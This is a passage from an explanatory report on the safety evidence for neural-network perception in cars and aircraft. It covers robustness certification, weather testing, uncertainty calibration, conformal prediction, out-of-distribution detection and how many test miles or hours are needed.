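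Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network, so it also works for very large ones. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives this answer on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, the vote stays the same for every picture within the radius

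$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and $R$ is 1.16.

This radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With a radius of 1.16, an attacker could change one number from its minimum to its maximum, or change all of them by 0.003, which is less than one brightness step.

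The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy. If 1,000 random copies all receive the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all receive the same answer, the radius rises only to 1.9. Even with the smaller sample, certifying every picture from a camera that takes 30 a second would require 30,000 runs of the network per second.

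The guarantee applies only to the vote, so it doesn't cover a car that runs the network once per picture without noise. Heavy noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reached a guaranteed accuracy of 49% for a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object.

### Does a proof carry over to a retrained network?

Training starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called a seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a small network on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The copies were almost equally accurate, with a mean accuracy of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points.

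Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test pictures per copy, with five minutes for each picture. For changes of up to 0.007, it proved the copies robust on an average of 54.3% of the pictures. The standard deviation between copies was 28.9 percentage points, and the best and worst copies were 83 points apart. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

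A carmaker that retrains its detector with the same code and data therefore has to verify the new weights, even if the accuracy is identical, because the earlier proofs may not hold even roughly. An update plan like those the FDA approves would need a separate criterion for robustness, because an accuracy test could miss a large loss of robustness.

If developers train ten copies of a network and keep the most robust, the proofs for that copy are valid, but its lead over the others may be specific to the pictures used to choose it. To check this, Le and Cao split their 100 pictures into halves and compared each copy's results on the two. For the digits, a copy that did well on one half almost always did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For the Mars pictures, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of the disturbance.

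The weak result for Mars may partly reflect the small test. With 50 pictures, chance alone can shift a share of 62% by about 7 points, and the copies differed by only about 6 points where the correlation was lowest. Le and Cao also point out that their standard deviations exceed the improvements reported in 11 papers on provable robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. This is a good reason to ask for such intervals, although Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for provable robustness may vary less.

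### Robust answers to unfamiliar pictures

A verification tool could also run during use, so that the system accepts an answer only if it is provably stable. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested this on traffic signs from ten classes in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024). Without the check, a network classified about 90% of the pictures correctly and 8% incorrectly. When the check required a small proven margin, the system accepted correct answers for about 80% of the pictures and incorrect answers for 2%. The check removed three quarters of the mistakes but only a ninth of the correct answers, which is worthwhile if the car has a safe fallback for rejected pictures.

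The check is much less useful for pictures unlike the training data. Franco and colleagues proved that networks built from $\max(0, \cdot)$ will, under mild conditions, give provably stable answers to almost any input that is far enough from the training data. In the small network with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the answer at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ is stable for changes of less than 0.125. At $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 5$, the margin is $-2$, and the answer is stable for changes of less than 1. At $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 50$, it is stable for changes of less than 12.25. Far from the origin, the network is a fixed linear formula, so the lead of one answer over the other keeps growing. Larger changes can therefore be proved harmless even if the network was never trained on anything near those inputs.

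Cameras can't produce such extreme inputs, because the brightness of a pixel has a maximum, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge this. But their experiments also included ordinary pictures. They trained a network on traffic signs with a method meant to make it less confident about other objects, then compared traffic signs with pictures of animals and vehicles. In a random pair of a sign and an unrelated picture, the sign should have the larger provable margin. It did in only about 19% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For networks trained in other ways, the figure was between 55% and 72% across three collections of unrelated pictures. A proof of local robustness therefore can't replace a method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

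### Why fog is not a small disturbance

A simple formula for fog mixes the light from an object with grey light from the fog itself:

$$I' = t\,I + (1 - t)\,A$$

Fog changes a pixel's brightness from $I$ to $tI + (1-t)A$, where $t$ is the share of light that gets through and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has brightness 0.2 and the road behind it 0.5. If half the light gets through and the fog has brightness 0.8, the coat's brightness rises to 0.5 and the road's to 0.65. The coat's change of 0.3 is about 38 times the $2/255$ change covered by many robustness proofs.

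Proving robustness for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ would not solve this. Even $\varepsilon = 0.15$ allows every pixel of the coat and the road to become 0.35, which erases the pedestrian, so no network should still give the same answer. The definition allows every combination of changes up to the limit, including ones that remove the object, whereas fog changes all the pixels in a related way.

A better approach is to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every fog strength $t$ between, say, 0.5 and 1. All the pictures then lie along a single line, so the tool has far fewer possibilities to cover. In one similar set of tasks from the competition, the pictures change as the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 tasks. However, the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees, far less than a car's camera shakes on any road.

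The formula also has to describe real conditions accurately. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters the light of headlamps, and a raindrop on the lens distorts the scene behind it. A proof based on a simple formula that leaves out these effects doesn't show that the network is robust to them.

Training against small disturbances doesn't reliably help with larger natural ones either. Franco and colleagues compared an ordinary traffic-sign network with one that had also trained on adversarial examples:

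| Test pictures | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.7% | 90.8% |
| Blurred | 91.7% | 85.7% |
| Rotated by up to 30 degrees | 63.8% | 71.9% |
| Changed in size | 38.6% | 38.6% |

Adversarial training improved robustness to rotation, did not affect it for changes in size, and reduced it for blur. A carmaker would therefore have to test a network against each kind of disturbance separately.

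### Tests in real weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors only on clear daytime pictures and tested them in other conditions. They used a common score that counts a detection as correct if the type of object is right and the predicted box overlaps the true box by at least half, measured as intersection over union (IoU). Missed objects and false alarms both lower the score.

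| Condition | Loss in score, all four kinds of object | Loss in score, people only |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Night | 50–63% | 35–49% |

The detector with the best score in clear weather found 55% of the labelled people by day and 36% at night. Even the daytime figure would be far too low for use in a car, although such datasets include many people who appear small or are partly hidden.

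A few missed trucks can change the average score at night a lot, because cars, buses, trucks and people count equally towards it and the night pictures contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars. The clear pictures also come from a different collection from the bad-weather ones, with other streets and cameras, so some of the loss may not be due to the weather. And because the detectors had no bad-weather training, the figures show what happens when a carmaker leaves a condition out of training, rather than the best that current detectors can do.

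Fog appears almost harmless in this test, but *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that fog and low sun affected perception most. That study measured how much several networks disagreed with one another, in simulations and in real conditions, and found larger effects for more distant objects. The two results can both be right, because "fog" may mean a light haze or visibility of 30 metres. A useful test report therefore has to state the fog's density and the pedestrian's distance.

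Developers can keep differences between collections from distorting the comparison by adding disturbances to real footage, so that the same street appears with and without them. *DRIVE-C* (2026) does this for driving scenes at several levels of severity, covering problems such as glare, motion blur and partly blocked views. A carmaker could plot the share of pedestrians its detector misses against the severity of the glare and set the limit of the operational design domain before the curve turns upwards. The glare is artificial, though, so it makes sense to test with both artificial and real disturbances and check whether they cause roughly the same loss in performance.

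Dirty lenses have had less attention. According to *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), a shortage of data has held back research on dirty and obstructed cameras, although newer public datasets have eased it. Researchers have tried restoring the images with software, adapting networks to poor images, and detecting blocked lenses. Detection seems the safest of these for a car because it allows the car to slow down or wash the lens, whereas a restored image contains only a guess at what is behind the mud.

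A US crash investigation shows why robustness matters. In October 2024, the regulator NHTSA began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a camera-based system that a driver must supervise. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation was prompted by four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. NHTSA moved to a more detailed stage in March 2026. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (Electrek) reports that this stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles and typically precedes a recall.

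CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that, in the crashes it had reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings don't establish what any particular network did wrong, but they suggest a test that an authority could run without access to the network. On a test track, it could dirty or dazzle the camera in steps and record whether the car warns the driver or slows down before it stops detecting a dummy pedestrian.

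## How can a network show that it is unsure?

A network can report a confidence with each answer, give a set of possible answers instead of one, or trigger a warning when an input looks unfamiliar. Developers can check the confidences and sets fairly well for the conditions they planned for. All three methods can fail on inputs that nobody planned for, and a network's answer to such an input can be wrong even if it is provably stable.

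### Noise and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty about whether a grey shape at dusk is a child or a rubbish bin is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise, hidden objects and chance. More training pictures of the same quality would not reduce it, but a better camera or a closer look might.

The person in the carnival costume is an example of epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more training data of the right kind would reduce.

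*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) compares fair dice with loaded dice. Anyone can calculate how far the sum of ten fair dice is likely to be from its average. If the dice are loaded in an unknown way, the same calculation still produces a figure, but the wrong one. A network's stated confidence has the same weakness because it is itself an output, and like any other output it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

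### Why a confidence score is not a probability

Most classifiers turn their scores $a_j$ into confidences $c_j$ that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

$$c_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

If the score for "pedestrian" is 4 and the score for "no pedestrian" is 2, the confidence in "pedestrian" is 88%. Doubling every score the network produces raises that confidence to 98%. This doesn't change which score is higher in any picture, so the network is exactly as accurate as before, and at least one of the two confidences must be misleading.

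Training tends to make confidences too high. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that the labels assign 100% probability to the right answer, even for a picture that would leave a person in doubt. The training algorithm can therefore keep reducing the loss by widening the gap between scores, long after the network classifies the training pictures correctly.

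In a calibrated network, confidence matches accuracy at every level, and expected calibration error measures how far a network falls short of this. Developers sort test pictures into groups by confidence, compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence, and weight the gaps by the size $n_b$ of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

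| Pictures | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
| 300 | 80% | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 200 | 60% | 120 | 60% | 0 points |

Here the error is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 5.5$ percentage points.

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidences with little computation. Developers divide all the network's scores by one number, which they choose using data kept out of training. This changes the confidences but none of the answers. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could cut calibration error from about 17% to about 1% in a network that recognizes 100 kinds of object.

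A network can have a small calibration error and still be useless. If 3% of pictures contain a pedestrian, a network that reports a 3% chance for every picture is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which pictures contain one. The error also counts excessive caution and overconfidence equally, although only overconfidence is likely to kill someone. Valentin therefore suggests a one-sided rule for safety-critical systems: situations that a network rates as safe with probability $p$ must be safe at least that often.

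### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

A single confidence score can't separate noise from lack of knowledge, but comparing the scores of several networks can help. An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, often on the same data with different random seeds. If two networks both put the chance of a pedestrian at 50%, this suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If one outputs 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently did not determine how to classify the picture.

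Entropy makes the comparison precise. For a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for certainty. The entropy of the average prediction measures the total doubt, and the average of the networks' own entropies estimates the part due to noise. The remainder measures disagreement:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

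For the two networks that both report 50%, this is $1 - 1 = 0$. For the two that report 99% and 1%, it is $1 - 0.08 = 0.92$.

A Bayesian network of this kind replaces each fixed weight with a range of plausible values. Developers start with a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and update it with the training data $D$. The prediction is then an average over all possible weights $w$:

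$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Nobody can compute a network's uncertainty exactly when it has millions of weights, so engineers approximate it. One popular method, dropout sampling, runs the same network many times with different connections switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary.

The main drawback of these methods is the extra computing. If a car's camera takes 30 pictures a second, an ensemble of five networks needs 150 network runs per second, and dropout sampling with 20 runs per picture needs 600. The ensemble also takes five times as much training and memory. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that sampling delays the answer on a vehicle's computer, although researchers have found ways to approximate the result without repeated runs.

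Disagreement between networks is a good reason to distrust an answer, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. Valentin gives several ways in which networks can agree on an input that none of them can handle. Similar networks may extend the same wrong pattern beyond their data. Very large scores all turn into confidences close to 1, which hides any difference between them. Bayesian models with the same prior may all fall back on it. Valentin suggests building the networks differently, for example with different operations between layers, but it is a conjecture that this helps on unfamiliar inputs, and it doesn't guarantee that the networks will disagree.

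### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's confidences into a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses. Suppose a network has to tell pedestrians, cyclists and lamp posts apart, and the carmaker accepts a 10% error rate. The developers take 999 labelled pictures that they did not use for training. For each picture, they compute a score of one minus the network's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means the network did badly.

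They then sort the scores from smallest to largest. With $n$ calibration pictures and an error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 1000 \times 0.9 \rceil = 900$$

If the 900th smallest score is 0.7, then for a new picture the system outputs every answer with a score of 0.7 or less, meaning every answer with at least 30% confidence. If the network gives 55% to "pedestrian", 35% to "cyclist" and 10% to "lamp post", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

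The new picture brings the number of scores to 1,000. If it is the same kind of picture as the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. In those cases, the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even for a bad network, but a bad network produces larger sets, and a set with all three answers gives no information about which one is right.

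The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration pictures. For any one set of 999, the true rate will usually be between 88% and 92%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a guarantee for the particular set used, but this requires the stronger assumption that all scores are independent and come from the same distribution.

The 90% is also an average over conditions. If nine in ten pictures show daylight, the sets could be right for 95% of those and only 45% of the night pictures. Developers can calibrate separately for night or for pedestrians if they have enough pictures of each.

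Low error rates require a lot of calibration data. The cut-off exists only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$, so an error rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration pictures. With fewer, the set has to include every possible answer. Conformal prediction alone is therefore impractical for reaching the $10^{-9}$ that aviation authorities require for catastrophic failures.

### When the calibration data no longer match

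The counting argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that changing their order would not change their joint distribution. Under this assumption, someone who received all 1,000 pictures in random order could not tell which one was new. They could easily tell if the 999 calibration pictures all showed daylight and the new one showed a street at night.

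Suppose the network gives the right answer at least 30% confidence in only 70% of night pictures. The cut-off of 0.7 stays the same, so the sets contain the right answer 70% of the time instead of 90%, and the output does not show the drop.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a general limit on how far coverage, the rate at which the sets contain the right answer, can fall when the data change. The drop is at most the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If coverage was set at 90%, and 95% of new pictures resemble the calibration data while 5% come from some other condition, the distance is at most 0.05 and coverage is at least 85%. If all the new pictures are different, the distance may be 1, in which case the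 limit guarantees nothing.

In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues published a correction that gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), the relation between inputs and right answers must stay the same, and developers must know how much more or less common each kind of input has become. If 5% of calibration pictures show night scenes but half of those on the road do, each night picture gets a weight of 10 and each day picture about 0.53. Coverage then returns to 90%. However, about 50 night pictures now carry half the weight, so the cut-off is roughly as uncertain as one from 190 equally weighted pictures.

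In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, and errors in these estimates weaken the guarantee. Weighting doesn't help if the calibration data contain no night pictures.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use unlabelled pictures from the new conditions. The network labels them itself, and the method replaces some of those labels with random ones where the network is unsure. In tests on three standard collections of small pictures, this recovered part of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger. They also derived a lower limit on coverage, but it depends on the size of the shift, which a carmaker would still have to bound.

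The system can invalidate its own calibration by changing its behavior. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* studies robots whose safety margins come from conformal prediction. When the margins change, the robots behave differently and produce data that differs from the calibration data. Similarly, a car that starts braking earlier at dusk would see pedestrians from different distances than before.

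### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch the inputs for which calibration fails. A detector scores how familiar each input is and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. The simplest detector uses the network's confidence in its top prediction as the score.

Researchers usually test detectors on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes near cases, which show new kinds of object similar to the known ones, from far cases, such as handwritten digits shown to a network that classifies animals and vehicles. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

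The table combines results for plain confidence from *AOE* (2026) with results for a newer detector from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). The newer detector uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, and compares each picture with the names of known things and the names of unrelated things.

| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | Near, average of several collections | Plain confidence | 88.0% |
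| 10 kinds of object | Far, average of several collections | Plain confidence | 90.7% |
| 100 kinds of object | Near, average of several collections | Plain confidence | 80.3% |
| 100 kinds of object | Far, average of several collections | Plain confidence | 77.8% |
| 10 kinds of object | Near, one collection | CLIP-based | 91.8% |
| 100 kinds of object | Near, one collection | CLIP-based | 84.2% |
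| 1,000 kinds of object | Near, one collection | CLIP-based | 84.2% |

The newer detector seems modestly better, but the comparison is rough because the detectors were tested on different unfamiliar pictures. CLIP was also trained on a vast range of pictures from the internet, so "unfamiliar" here means only that an object is not on the list of known kinds. With plain confidence, a threshold that catches 95% of the near cases also flags 48% of familiar pictures when there are 10 known kinds of object, and 55% when there are 100.

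A carmaker can't choose a detector by its published score alone. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detection methods on 56 versions of the same network design, trained in different ways, to isolate the effect of training on detection. Developers should at least test a detector together with the network it will accompany, and test it again whenever they retrain the network.

Even an excellent detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A million frames then include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it catches 95. It also raises 49,995 false alarms among the other 999,900. The share of alarms that are right is

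$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.2\%$$

At 30 frames a second, this means three false alarms every two seconds, and no car could slow down for each of them. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar frames are.

Developers could make the system wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, five consecutive ones would occur only about three times in ten million. But neighbouring frames look alike, so an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next.

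It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar. Valentin describes a runway picture with an eagle in one corner. No training picture contained an eagle, yet the network should still find the runway. He therefore proposes judging whether the network is reliable for a given picture, partly by checking whether retrained copies give similar answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a related check during flight, in which the system discards the network's answer if the network has not found enough features relevant to landing.

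### A case study on the runway

Valentin's 2022 master's thesis at ETH Zürich, published online in March 2024, examines which of these methods could support certification. Its example is a network that uses camera pictures to help locate an aircraft on a runway. The network must estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, up to 10 metres either way, and how far it has turned, up to 15 degrees. It should reject pictures outside those ranges.

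The thesis defines a pass-or-fail test for calibration. For each probability, the network predicts a range that should contain the true position with that probability, and developers measure how often it does. This fraction may fall short of the stated probability by at most 10%. Developers repeat the test for subgroups such as times of day, because a network could be too cautious at noon and too confident at dusk. Each subgroup needs about 10,000 pictures so that a perfectly calibrated network fails by chance no more than 1% of the time.

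Valentin proposes handling unfamiliar pictures with an ensemble of about five networks built with different internal operations. The system uses the median estimate and rejects the picture if more than 15% of the ensemble's combined probability lies over two standard deviations from that median. Suppose four networks put the aircraft 2 metres from the centreline and one puts it at 5 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. About 24% of the probability then lies outside the range from 1 to 3 metres, so the system rejects the picture.

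The thesis proposes a concrete procedure that a regulator could use, but it does not test the network it describes or give evidence that any network passes the procedure. The 10% tolerance is also far too loose for a landing system that may mislead a pilot only once in 100,000 approaches.

Researchers at Stanford University and an Airbus subsidiary later ran experiments on systems for aircraft still approaching the runway. In these systems, a network marks the runway's corners in the picture, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to calculate the uncertainty in the position from the uncertainty in the corners. The fastest was about 100 times faster than the others and usually well calibrated, but it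 was overconfident in some situations.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks on 10,093 runway images and validated them on 1,261. The best network located the runway corners with an average error of half a pixel. The version they examined for calibration was slightly overconfident: its predicted standard deviations needed to be about 20% larger to match its actual errors.

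The 2025 study doesn't rely on stated confidence alone. It adapts a check from satellite navigation that looks for contradictions between measurements. Software finds the aircraft position that best fits the four marked corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures the differences $r_i$ in pixels. It then divides each by its stated standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and adds the squares:

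$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

There are eight differences because each corner has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The fit uses up six of them, three for position and three for orientation. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the stated spread, the chance that $T$ exceeds a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 23 therefore gives one false alarm in about 100,000 pictures. If real errors are 20% larger than stated, the same threshold gives one in about 3,000, so calibration matters even for a check that doesn't simply trust the network's stated confidence.

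The team simulated a serious mistake by shifting the far end of the runway by 184 metres, and the check clearly separated these cases from normal ones. The check would miss a mistake that moved all four corners consistently, because some other aircraft position would then fit them perfectly. The geometry also makes the simulated mistake easy to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how often the check would catch a network's real mistakes.

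*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a protection level, which is a limit on the position error that should hold even if the check has missed a fault. Aviation authorities already use such limits for satellite navigation. If the protection level exceeds what is safe for the landing, the system counts as unavailable and the crew uses other instruments.

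In a simulation one kilometre from the runway, the protection level for distance along the approach was over 400 metres when using four runway corners, which is useless for landing. With 30 marked points, it fell below 26 metres. The calculation allows dangerous undetected errors in one case in 100,000, and assumes that each point is badly wrong in one picture in 10,000, independently of the others. Satellite operators have records to support such figures, but nobody has such records for a network.

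With four corners, the method can guard against only one faulty corner at a time, so it matters a lot whether faults are independent. If they are, two or more occur together in about six of every 100 million pictures. If one fault in ten also affected a second corner, perhaps because of fog, two or more would occur together in four of every 100,000 pictures, which is more than the whole allowance.

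*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds calibrated uncertainty to an existing detector after training, so developers can keep the detector they have. *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that studies of camera-based landing typically use private data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail. An outside assessor would struggle to judge from such studies how far the calibration applies.

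### Which outputs count as evidence?

An assessor needs a claim that a test could disprove. Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest treating uncertainty as a detector for particular faults, such as a missed pedestrian or a car mistaken for a tree. A continuous confidence score is then used only to make a yes-or-no decision, and the important figure is diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that the detector catches. If a network misreads 1% of signs and a fixed confidence threshold flags 60% of those mistakes, 0.4% of signs are still misread without warning.

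| Output | Use as evidence | Main use for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | None | Ranking pictures for review |
| Calibration error | Yes, with independent data for each condition | Choosing a correction such as temperature scaling |
| Ensemble disagreement | Only with a fixed threshold and measured diagnostic coverage | Finding gaps in the training data |
| Conformal sets | Yes, with an argument that calibration and use match | Comparing networks by the size of their sets |
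| Out-of-distribution alarms | Only for the kinds of input tested, with false-alarm rates | Collecting unusual pictures for retraining |
| Protection levels | Yes, once someone has measured the fault rates | Deciding how many points to mark |

The pedestrian detector's most dangerous fault, missing a pedestrian completely, is also the hardest to cover, because object detectors attach a confidence only to the boxes they draw. Even well-calibrated confidences don't reveal a pedestrian who has no box. The carmaker therefore has to measure misses against labelled pictures, and needs something besides the boxes, such as radar, to detect them on the road.

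## What can testing prove about use that differs from training?

A carmaker can measure how often its detector misses people by testing it on labelled pictures and on real roads. But it may run too few tests to find a rare failure, or test in conditions that differ from those its customers will meet. More tests of the same kind can reveal rare failures but don't make up for missing conditions. For example, a million accident-free trips in daylight are good evidence about driving in daylight but almost none about driving in snow at night.

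### How many tests without a failure are enough?

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that happens, an assessor can reject, at 95% confidence, every failure rate that would have made the result less than 5% likely. The number of trials needed is therefore

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

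because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a developer needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. The rule also works for hours or miles if failures occur at a constant rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free use needed | Time for 100 vehicles running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| One failure per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 125 days |
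| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years at 25 miles per hour |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

The 275 million miles come from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock at the American research institute RAND. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate matches that of human drivers, and concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale. The same approach is hopeless for catastrophic airliner failures, which are allowed at most once in a billion hours.

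The distances in the table also assume that no failures occur. If one death occurs, the factor of 3 rises to about 4.7, and the cars need to drive 435 million miles. A system must be far better than the requirement to have a good chance of proving that it meets it. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of getting through $3/p$ trials without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows has a 74% chance.

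The independence of trials matters as much as their number. Thirty pictures from one second of driving are closer to one trial than to thirty. Failures can also cluster. A power cut that darkens every traffic light in a city could cause failures across a whole fleet in one evening, after years without any.

### What do robotaxi records show?

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. At the rate they used, human driving over the same distance would lead to about three deaths, so even a very low count could be due to luck. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths and doesn't report them as a separate category.

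Less severe crashes are common enough for a comparison. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, while its cars had about 3. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the figures are 93 for human drivers and 7 for Waymo's cars. Chance can't explain gaps this large. For example, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of up to about 9, which is still about 85% below the human figure.

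These are a company's figures about its own product, but Waymo publishes the data behind them, and an independent study supports them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report, so the researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall crash result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the cars had 4% more crashes in a small sample.

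The record is strong evidence that this service injures fewer people than human drivers do on these streets, but much weaker evidence about other places. Waymo points out that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and its comparison leaves out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

The comparison is also with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a car could be safer than that average and still fall short of the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. The figures describe a whole service, including many sensors and staff who can advise a car remotely, so they don't measure how often any one network fails to detect a person.

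Outsiders cannot do the calculation for other companies. IIHS counted 50 comparable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

### Do old miles count for new software?

The zero-failure rule assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends RAND's conclusion but states this assumption explicitly. Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't satisfy it because they combine every version of the software since the service began. Waymo combines the versions to have enough data, and most traffic-safety studies also group versions.

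Suppose Waymo releases a new version and it drives 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have about 2.1 such crashes over that distance, so a version no better than they are would still have a 12% chance of having none. Ruling this out at 95% confidence takes about 14 million miles without such a crash. A fleet that covers 5 million miles a week can drive that far in three weeks. The same test for deaths would take more than a year, and by then the company would probably have changed the software again.

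Most updates to a self-driving system leave most of its driving unchanged, so discarding the earlier test miles after every update is too pessimistic. But an assessor can't simply add the old miles to the new ones, because a small change in the weights can cause a failure that the old version never had. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can compromise by starting with a degree of belief based on the earlier evidence and revising it as new results come in.

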